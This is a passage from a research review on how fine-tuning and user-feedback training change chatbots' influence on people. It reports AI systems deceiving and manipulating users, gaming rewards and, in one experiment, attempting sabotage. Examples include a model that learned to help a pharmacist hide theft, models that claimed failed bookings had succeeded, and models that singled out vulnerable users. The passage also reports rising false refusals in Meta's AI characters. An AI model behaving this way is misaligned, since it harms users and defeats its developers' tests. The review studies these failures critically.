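Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. That is plausible, but the small model that matched GPT-4o also depended on GPT-4o. The reward model that scored its replies at every turn of a conversation was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The training data for the reward model came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and the researchers have not published the raw logs, for privacy reasons. Someone who could not afford to pay that many people would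 need another source of data, such as simulated audiences, if those turned out to be good substitutes. An open model might be able to do the scoring, but the experiments did not test one.

Once somebody has trained a good reward model, however, others can add it to their own chatbots at little extra cost. The developer of an open model cannot know how many such chatbots exist, and the people running them may have no reason to test or report the chatbots' influence on users.

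### Narrow training, broad side effects

Training can also make a model more harmful when nobody is trying to influence users. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes the misbehavior as malicious advice and deception, and Kaplan mentions that one model asserted that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the values developers wanted a model to have.

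Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither had the same effect. Since similar code did little damage when the request had a harmless reason, the broad change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, and not simply on flaws in the code.

To measure the effect, researchers ask the fine-tuned model unrelated questions and have another model grade its answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Later studies adopted the scoring method of Betley and colleagues, which counts an answer scoring below 30 as misaligned and excludes refusals and incoherent replies.

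Later results vary widely. Kaplan reports that when Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code in 2025, only 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when the models had to answer in a structured data format. Qwen 2.5 models had also been relatively resistant to this effect in the original experiments.

Bad advice can have a much larger effect. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took questions about extreme sports and paired each dangerous answer with a harmless one. They trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on either the dangerous or the harmless answers, using 1,000 examples per run. When asked unrelated questions, the models trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned replies 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at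 most 0.46% for those trained on harmless answers. The questions and the training method were the same, so the content of the answers caused the difference.

Resistance depends on the training data as well as the model. Kaplan found that Qwen 2.5 7B, from the family that had resisted misalignment from insecure code, became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. In one run, 4% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 29% after training on subtly false professional advice. Nghiem and colleagues also trained the four models on number sequences with sinister associations, which Betley and colleagues had designed to cause emergent misalignment, and found no such effect in any of them. A company that has fine-tuned a model safely on one dataset therefore can't assume that the next dataset will be safe.

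*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the kind of harm also depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. Harmful recommendations are the more obvious risk to a user's choices, because people ask chatbots for advice and may follow it.

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning erodes alignment from earlier training. *Follow the Gradient* describes another explanation, that general misalignment is more stable and fits the training examples better than a narrow rule about when to write bad code. If erosion is the main cause, additional safety training might repair much of the damage. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the competing explanations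 rest on different models and datasets, so the existing results cannot show which is correct.

A developer can cause a similar problem while improving a model's programming skills. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its training rewards for coding tasks and then became misaligned in other areas, even attempting sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat tests but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. A chatbot that passes its usual tests after an update may still treat users badly when it acts on their behalf.

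### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Businesses fine-tune models for specialized work such as customer service and legal research, usually on data that contains nothing dangerous. According to Kaplan, Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that such benign training can weaken a model's safety training. The model then usually refuses fewer harmful requests, which is a different failure from emergent misalignment. For example, it might write a manipulative letter that it would previously have refused to write. The letter's recipients would be at risk, but users who had never asked for anything harmful might see no change.

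Kaplan credits Nghiem and colleagues with finding that long fine-tuning on benign instruction data weakened resistance to sycophancy, a change that affects users directly. The result suggests that further training on ordinary tasks can make a model more sycophantic, even without a reward based on users' ratings like the one in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

Not every harmless dataset makes a model dangerous. In the extreme sports experiment, training on the harmless answers caused almost no misaligned behaviour, but it changed the models' internal activity along directions that the researchers had associated with traits such as honesty and sycophancy. In Llama, this change was 72% as large as the change after training on the dangerous answers. A large change inside a model can thus have little visible effect on its answers, at least to the questions in the test.

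### From test answers to effects on people

Nghiem and colleagues used no human participants, and Kaplan's calibrated measurements of drift also describe a model's answers rather than its effect on users. A misalignment rate of 26% does not measure how many users would act on the bad advice. Most people would probably ignore a chatbot that proposed to enslave humanity, but they might well believe one that recommended a slightly excessive dose of a common medicine, and a grader could easily miss that mistake.

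The effect of sycophancy on users is also hard to predict from a model's test answers. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user already thinks, so it may change fewer minds than a candid one, but it could still make the user more certain of a bad decision.

The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions comes closest to filling this gap. It measured how training of unknown purpose changed the model's effect on people, and the change was larger than the gain from the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built for persuasion. But the comparison covers only one pair of versions, both instructed to persuade, and persuasiveness may have been one of the developer's aims.

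Paired datasets like the one on extreme sports would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on risky financial advice and another on prudent answers to the same questions, then have each participant discuss an investment decision with a randomly chosen copy. To protect participants, the researchers could use small stakes and correct the advice afterwards. If people who talked to the copy trained on risky advice chose riskier investments, the difference between the groups would measure how much the training had changed the model's influence. If both groups made the same choices, the training would have made the model's answers worse without changing what people did.

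## Why might a system that learns from users come to manipulate them?

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the examples that the models learned from. When a chatbot learns from its users, the training instead favors answers that lead to thumbs-up ratings, return visits and long chats. Such training can produce a manipulative chatbot even if nobody wants one, because a user's rating depends on her mood, beliefs and knowledge as well as on the answer she has just read. The chatbot can raise its ratings by changing any of these through its answers.

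Let $s_t$ be the user's state in round t and $a_t$ the chatbot's answer. Then the feedback $r_t$ and the user's next state are

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

where R describes how she rates answers and T how answers change her. If training adds up feedback over several rounds, it rewards an answer partly for the state in which it leaves the user, since her next rating depends on that state.

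Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot on two evenings whether her manager is unhappy with her, and rates each answer. With invented numbers, honest answers get 0.6 each evening, or 1.2 in total. If the chatbot instead hints on the first evening that her job is at risk, she dislikes the answer and rates it 0.5, but she comes back anxious and rates soothing words 0.8, for a total of 1.3. A learner that maximizes only the current rating will answer honestly on the first evening, while one that maximizes the total will unsettle her first. If the second rating is weighted by a fraction γ, unsettling her scores higher when 0.5 + 0.8γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ, or γ > 0.5. Training can produce this behavior in a learner with no concept of anxiety, because it only has to try both ways of answering and add up the ratings.

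### How selection can undo short-sighted training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how training on one round at a time, a seemingly easy precaution against manipulation, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own incoming data. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its readers' tastes, but also by making those tastes more predictable or driving away readers who are hard to predict.

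In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour however long it trained, and revealed if it would. Short-sighted training hides the incentive to unsettle the office worker without removing it, so a change in the training procedure can reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues built a "unit test", a very small problem with a known right answer, to find out which procedures do this. In each round a program chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both this choice and the previous one.

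| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A program that always defects scores −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates scores 0. The designers want a short-sighted program, so defecting is the right answer here, despite its name. A program that cooperates gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face next, as the chatbot does when it unsettles the office worker.

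Simple learners trained only on the current reward almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side and, at intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. With this addition, the programs often failed, especially when populations were large and the intervals between replacements were short.

They failed even though selection used only the reward from the last round of each interval. A program that cooperates in that round has probably also cooperated in the round before, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though it would have earned more in that round by defecting.

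A company could select for manipulation by accident. Suppose it gives five versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the best ratings in the final week. Even if each version was trained only on single replies, the company could keep one that happens to make its users anxious early on, because they later rate its reassurance highly.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such failures by rotating the programs through copies of the environment, so that each program's sacrifice benefited whichever program came next. This reduced cooperation to near the level seen without selection, though it still reached 20% in one small population. Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs. Its estimates mixed the effect of cooperating with the effect of the good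 situations in which it usually cooperated.

The rotation did not work well in the researchers' more realistic simulation, a news recommender whose readers became more interested in whatever it showed them. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The researchers had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result shows only how much selection increased them. All of these programs are tiny compared with a language model, and the experiments show that the failure is possible but not how common it would be in a chatbot.

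### Which version of the user should count?

Rewarding a chatbot for what its users really want would help, but what they want can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses decision problems in which an AI system's actions can alter how a person evaluates later actions. In one of them, the system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates the exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100, so the total over three rounds of exposure is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round will therefore convert him. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have roughly this objective.

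No horizon is safe for every kind of influence. With a horizon of one round, the system would leave Bob alone, but a short horizon encourages other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. Only a system that counts later rounds will take that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can also favor honesty in the office worker's case. If she sees through the chatbot on a third evening and gives it 0.3, honesty wins again by 1.8 to 1.6.

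The other approach is to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for doing this and found a flaw in each. If the user judges each moment as it happens, the system has an incentive to make her easier to please. Judging everything by her final opinion is worse, because a system that changes her mind thoroughly enough gets the highest score for everything it did before then. Ordinary training on human ratings resembles this second rule, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

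A system that relies on a user's original wishes can lock her into them. If Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food, and months later she asks for some, the assistant will refuse whether she has given in to temptation or sensibly changed her mind. Original wishes can even give the system a reason to change someone. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

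Other rules use the preferences a person would have developed without the system, or forbid the system from changing the person's preferences at all. These rules give up the benefits of a good teacher or therapist, whose purpose is to change people. A developer could also declare one set of preferences correct, but someone would have to choose that set. The most cautious proposal allows only actions that every version of the person would prefer to inaction. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so this rule would not let the system act at all.

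Mathematics can't resolve the disagreement, because the same numbers could describe piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. If a child hated the lessons at first and later loved them, many people would want the influence. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But developers face the problem in practice. Training on thumbs-up ratings treats the preferences a user has just after reading a reply as the ones that count, even if nobody at the company has considered whether they should.

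### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

Whether a language model would actually discover manipulative strategies was still an open question when Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training. Other language models played the users, in about 128,000 starting situations of four kinds:

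- In therapy conversations, users described problems such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses, and gave high ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do.
- In booking conversations, users wanted a flight, table or ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and then tended to give higher ratings.
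- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions and liked agreement.

To imitate online learning on a small scale, the researchers had a simulated user score each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had earned a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had earned a thumbs-down, then trained the model to reply more like the first group and less like the second. The updated model talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

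Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for them. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide the theft. In the booking conversations, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks of risky actions in the advice conversations and agreed with even the most extreme views in the political ones. Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

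The advice conversations are closest to the example of the office worker, because the first reply changed what the user did, which changed the later rating. The therapy and political conversations lasted only one round, so the model received high ratings immediately. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten rounds, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Their results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a user's state, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a long plan to change that state.

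### Two users in a hundred

Most people would probably not give a chatbot a good rating for encouraging them to steal, so in a further experiment the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest reward sensible advice. The model saw notes on each user, like those a chatbot might keep in its memory, that described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% properly. Encouraging such behaviour in everyone would have lost the model far more in ratings than it gained, so it had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest score.

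The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to target those who liked red, and did so faster than before. In another version, the two groups started with identical messages and no distinguishing notes, so the model had to identify susceptible users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Deleting sensitive traits from a chatbot's memory would therefore offer limited protection if other details, or the conversation itself, reveal who is susceptible.

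### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into each training cycle (up to 75% of the data), reduced the harm in therapy conversations only slightly.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In booking conversations, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to go, which users are much less likely to notice than a missing ticket.

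Standard tests mostly failed to detect the changes. On two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Models that had received the extra safety examples scored better on the tests but still encouraged harm in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on the scores could have concluded that the extra examples had worked.

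A general test has little chance of catching a model that misbehaves only when it detects a particular kind of user, because few of the test's prompts resemble what such a user would write. AI judges could detect the more obvious harm in conversations like those used in training, but outside testers do not normally have such conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues have since measured manipulation in public policy, finance and health, using participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some of their earlier results appeared in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. But averages can still hide a large effect on a small minority of users. If a chatbot made 2% of its users 50 percentage points more likely to take a bad risk and did not affect anyone else, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point.

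### Newer models can target vulnerable customers on instruction

Llama 3 8B is now an old, small model, but later work suggests that the ability to use a person's weakness against them is common. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants. The researchers first recorded which of two options a model recommended on its own, then told it in the system prompt to get the customer to take the other. One simulated airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and said that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the instruction, but when told to get her to take the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to accept.

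Fourteen of the models followed such instructions. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve of the 14 used customers' distress or money troubles to push it. To check whether the models were targeting these customers or were pushier with everyone, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with one that said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. The corresponding difference for distress was 6.7 points.

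These models exploited customers' distress because they were instructed to, not because they had learned to from feedback. But if a model can already do this when told to, training on ratings or sales would only have to make the behaviour more frequent, not teach it. AI judges are also still weak at detecting it. Without special training, the best averaged 62% accuracy at distinguishing exploitative pressure from ordinary sales talk, while detectors trained for the purpose reached 79%.

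### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Feedback can come from an audience as well as from a conversation partner. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two texts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each said which text they preferred and why.

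In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the text that the majority chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then matched each trained model against its original version on new material and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
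|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a model pitching a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The simulated customers could not examine the case, so the model was not penalized for inventing this detail.

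The paper's headline figures make the effects look larger than its table does. The reported 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also links a 6.3% gain in sales to 14% more deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods. Each model wrote pitches for 1,024 test products, so the 14% is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance.

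Populist rhetoric in campaign statements increased more consistently, by 6% to 13% of its original level across both models and both methods. It increased by more when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar details instead of biographies. With that audience, election disinformation did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. Competition for approval can thus make a model more misleading, but it does not always do so (disinformation became less common in Llama's social media posts), and the kind of harm depends on the audience.

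### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

Both sets of experiments use language models to play people, and the models are poor substitutes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, rarely protested when the assistant made a mistake, and gave it higher ratings. On a 100-point index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76, while groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes role-playing models as predictable and unusually cooperative.

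Williams and colleagues also built the susceptibility into their simulated users. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool always to fail, or for risky actions to lead to better ratings. However, they argue that if even 2% of real users reward harmful replies, a system could learn in training to single them out. This is reasonable, but it assumes that those users rate replies often and consistently enough for the system to learn from them. The simulated users rated every reply, whereas real users often give no rating.

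Gullible simulators are also dangerous because developers can use them to train assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that small assistants trained on simulated users' own satisfaction did better on a checklist of user needs than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, and with much less computation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an assistant can learn to exploit simulated users' quirks to win their approval instead of doing the task. If so, the simulators' weaknesses would shape a product that real people use.

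The best evidence against the objection comes from experiments with people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same share as the simulated customers. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people. But the participants saw only sales texts, and El and Zou did not test whether the misleading ones attracted them. They also point out that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims.

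Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, come closer to testing the harm itself. They trained models to answer questions and write programs, then had people evaluate the results. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When they rewarded only correct answers and working programs, correctness rose but human approval rose only slightly or fell, which suggests that the models trained on the imperfect reward had learned persuasion as a separate skill from correctness.

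Williams and colleagues argue that ordinary users should be easier to game than paid evaluators, because a chatbot can learn about the user who will rate it but usually knows nothing about a paid evaluator. That is plausible for a lonely user who confides in a chatbot every night. But a user who acts on bad advice can find out that it was bad and lower her ratings or leave, while evaluators judge answers to questions they may not care about. Experiments with evaluators can't show which effect is stronger. That requires evidence from products trained on their own users' reactions, such as the live chatbots Meta has trained this way.

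## What happened when live chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training chatbots on their users' behaviour. One covers Meta AI, its general assistant, and the other covers the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the results on live users in both projects, so the papers can show what a model learns from feedback that real people give rarely and carelessly.

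### A reward for hearts

A user of Meta AI can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million examples from the live product, selected so that 10% had hearts. They used these examples to train a reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation.

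The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with users returning. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that earning hearts causes users to return.

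The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went through a live A/B test. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less. But none of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and a score can stop predicting users' reactions once a model is trained to raise it.

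Han and colleagues then trained three copies of a larger Llama 3 model. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in one copy, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. They randomly assigned users to the three copies, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
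|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million prompts without the new reward and 1,280 with the heaviest weighting. That increase is too large to be chance. The 9.7% figure is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Han and colleagues calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, but one person sends many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

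This feedback was far sparser than the ratings in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but evidently enough to learn from, because the reward model generalizes from the few replies people mark to the rest.

Tone changed most visibly, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Both retrained copies ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user says her day is going badly. Both the original and a retrained copy offer to listen, but the original ends by asking what is on her mind, while the retrained copy tells her that tough times are temporary and lists resources. The number of hearts can't show which reply would help an unhappy person more.

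The retrained models also learned to say goodbye. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The model with the heaviest weighting overused sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when a user typed gibberish it said goodbye turn after turn. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the developers wanted. The chatbot was ending conversations, whereas people usually fear that such training will prolong them. A reward for long chats would have discouraged the goodbyes but might have encouraged a worse form of reward hacking.

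The copy that earned 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, although the paper's introduction describes the gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both retrained copies, but the paper gives no margins of error, so the rise could be noise. Han and colleagues consider the 0.1 weighting the better balance. They also found that the reward model gave lower scores to some proper refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on it alone would have been even riskier.

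### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project, in which Meta developed 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters. Meta tried out seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released eight more afterwards, with A/B tests of those eight starting in August 2024. The paper's dated results run from January 2024 to April 2025, though its introduction gives September 2025 as the end of the work on the 15 versions.

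Each cycle after the launch started with users' conversations with the latest version. Meta filtered these for privacy and safety, reduced the number of near-duplicates and capped each character's share at 3%. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained reward models on those choices, then trained the chatbot to imitate high-scoring replies and used reinforcement learning to make it produce more of them. It tested candidate models offline and then in a live A/B test.

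Users' reactions played a smaller part than in the experiment with hearts. Meta built models to predict several of them, including whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used only these two, and only to help select replies for the chatbot to imitate, because Nie and colleagues found such predictions too easy to exploit as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so rewarding thumbs-ups risked the sycophancy that OpenAI had run into. This lends some support to the view that ordinary users' feedback is easier to exploit than paid evaluators' judgments.

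Users also influenced the loop through the A/B tests. When one reinforcement learning method produced more engagement than another, Meta switched to it. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, similar selection by results had undone training meant to make programs pursue only immediate rewards.

Training was more effective when the prompts came from conversations with the latest version of the model. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on these prompts and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts raised depth, one of Meta's two measures of engagement, by 10.6%.

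### What Meta counted as engagement

Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, and engagement depth measures how much they use them if they use them at all. For a group of n users,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(S_i > 0)}$$

where D is the set of periods in the test, such as its seven days, and $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user i was active in period d and 0 otherwise. $S_i$ is her total activity, for instance the number of messages she sent. The bottom of the second fraction counts the users who were active at all.

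Suppose 100 people could use the characters for a week, and 40 of them do so on a total of 140 days, each sending 50 messages over the week. Breadth is 140 out of a possible 700 days of use, or 0.2, and depth is 50 messages per active user. If a new version attracts ten more people who send five messages each, depth falls to 41, although nobody is sending fewer messages. A version that drives away casual users can likewise raise depth without anyone sending more. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because depth counts only active users, and the version may affect which users stay active.

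In each test, Meta sent about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one for seven days. The reward model's win rate in the table is how often it preferred the new version's reply to the current version's on the same prompt. Internal conversations come from Meta's testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
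|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (n.s.) | +3.5% (n.s.) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (n.s.) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (n.s.) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (n.s.) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

"n.s." means not statistically significant. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. Their table shows that seven versions improved each measure but only six improved both, because breadth fell with version 8 and depth fell with version 12. For four versions, the improvements in both measures were statistically significant.

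Some of the gain came from new features. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and version 10 could send them unprompted, which the paper calls that version's main driver of engagement.

People choose how often to return to a chatbot and how long to stay, so a significant lift in either is itself an influence drift from the previous version. The total drift since launch is harder to establish, because Nie and colleagues report no test of version 15 against the version Meta launched. The eight results would multiply to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth if every lift had lasted and each version had been tested against its immediate predecessor, but novelty may have inflated some of the lifts. Nie and colleagues also plot the growth in total engagement, but acknowledge that model updates don't account for all of it.

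### The failure of version 12

By the reward model's scores, version 12 was the biggest improvement yet, and its replies to users' prompts won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version's. But people who used it in the live test were 2.9% less active. On prompts from internal conversations, its replies won only 43.7% of comparisons.

Nie and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and is reliable only for replies that resemble them. Training a chatbot hard to maximise the reward model's score pushes the chatbot towards replies unlike any that annotators have judged, for which a high score means little. The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in later batches of live chats only 50% to 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

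Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The paper attributes the recovery of versions 13 to 15 to staying within this limit, but version 14 scored 68.1% on users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other public version. But one failure isn't enough to show where the limit on either number should be.

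### Does a monitored loop correct itself?

Nie and colleagues argue that when a version got worse in some respect, Meta saw it in the metrics and adjusted the data or the annotators' guidelines until later versions recovered. Their clearest example is false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request. The rate on internal conversations rose from 19.6% in version 1 to 29% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15.

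The evidence on style is less consistent. The main text describes a spike in emoji use at versions 11 and 12, which Meta then moderated. But the appendix reports emojis in only 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' replies, well below the 27.8% for version 1, and gives no figures for later versions. It therefore shows neither the spike nor the correction, though the main text and appendix may be based on different sets of conversations.

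The share of replies with positive sentiment, as rated by another language model, rose by a third. The appendix lists 47.3% for version 1 and 63% for version 8, with no values for later versions. More than half of the rise came before the launch, so live users' reactions can't have caused that part.

An experiment with emojis shows that a loop can amplify a habit even when it isn't rewarded. Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that they could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations, so they started to clean the conversations as well as the reward.

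A loop of this kind can correct only the faults that somebody measures. The faults that Meta describes correcting, such as needless refusals, preachy replies, endless repetition and answering Hindi speakers in English, also annoy users, so Meta could fix them without losing engagement. Faults that users enjoy are harder to correct. A character that tells a lonely man that his friends don't understand him might raise both breadth and depth, and none of the published metrics would show a problem.

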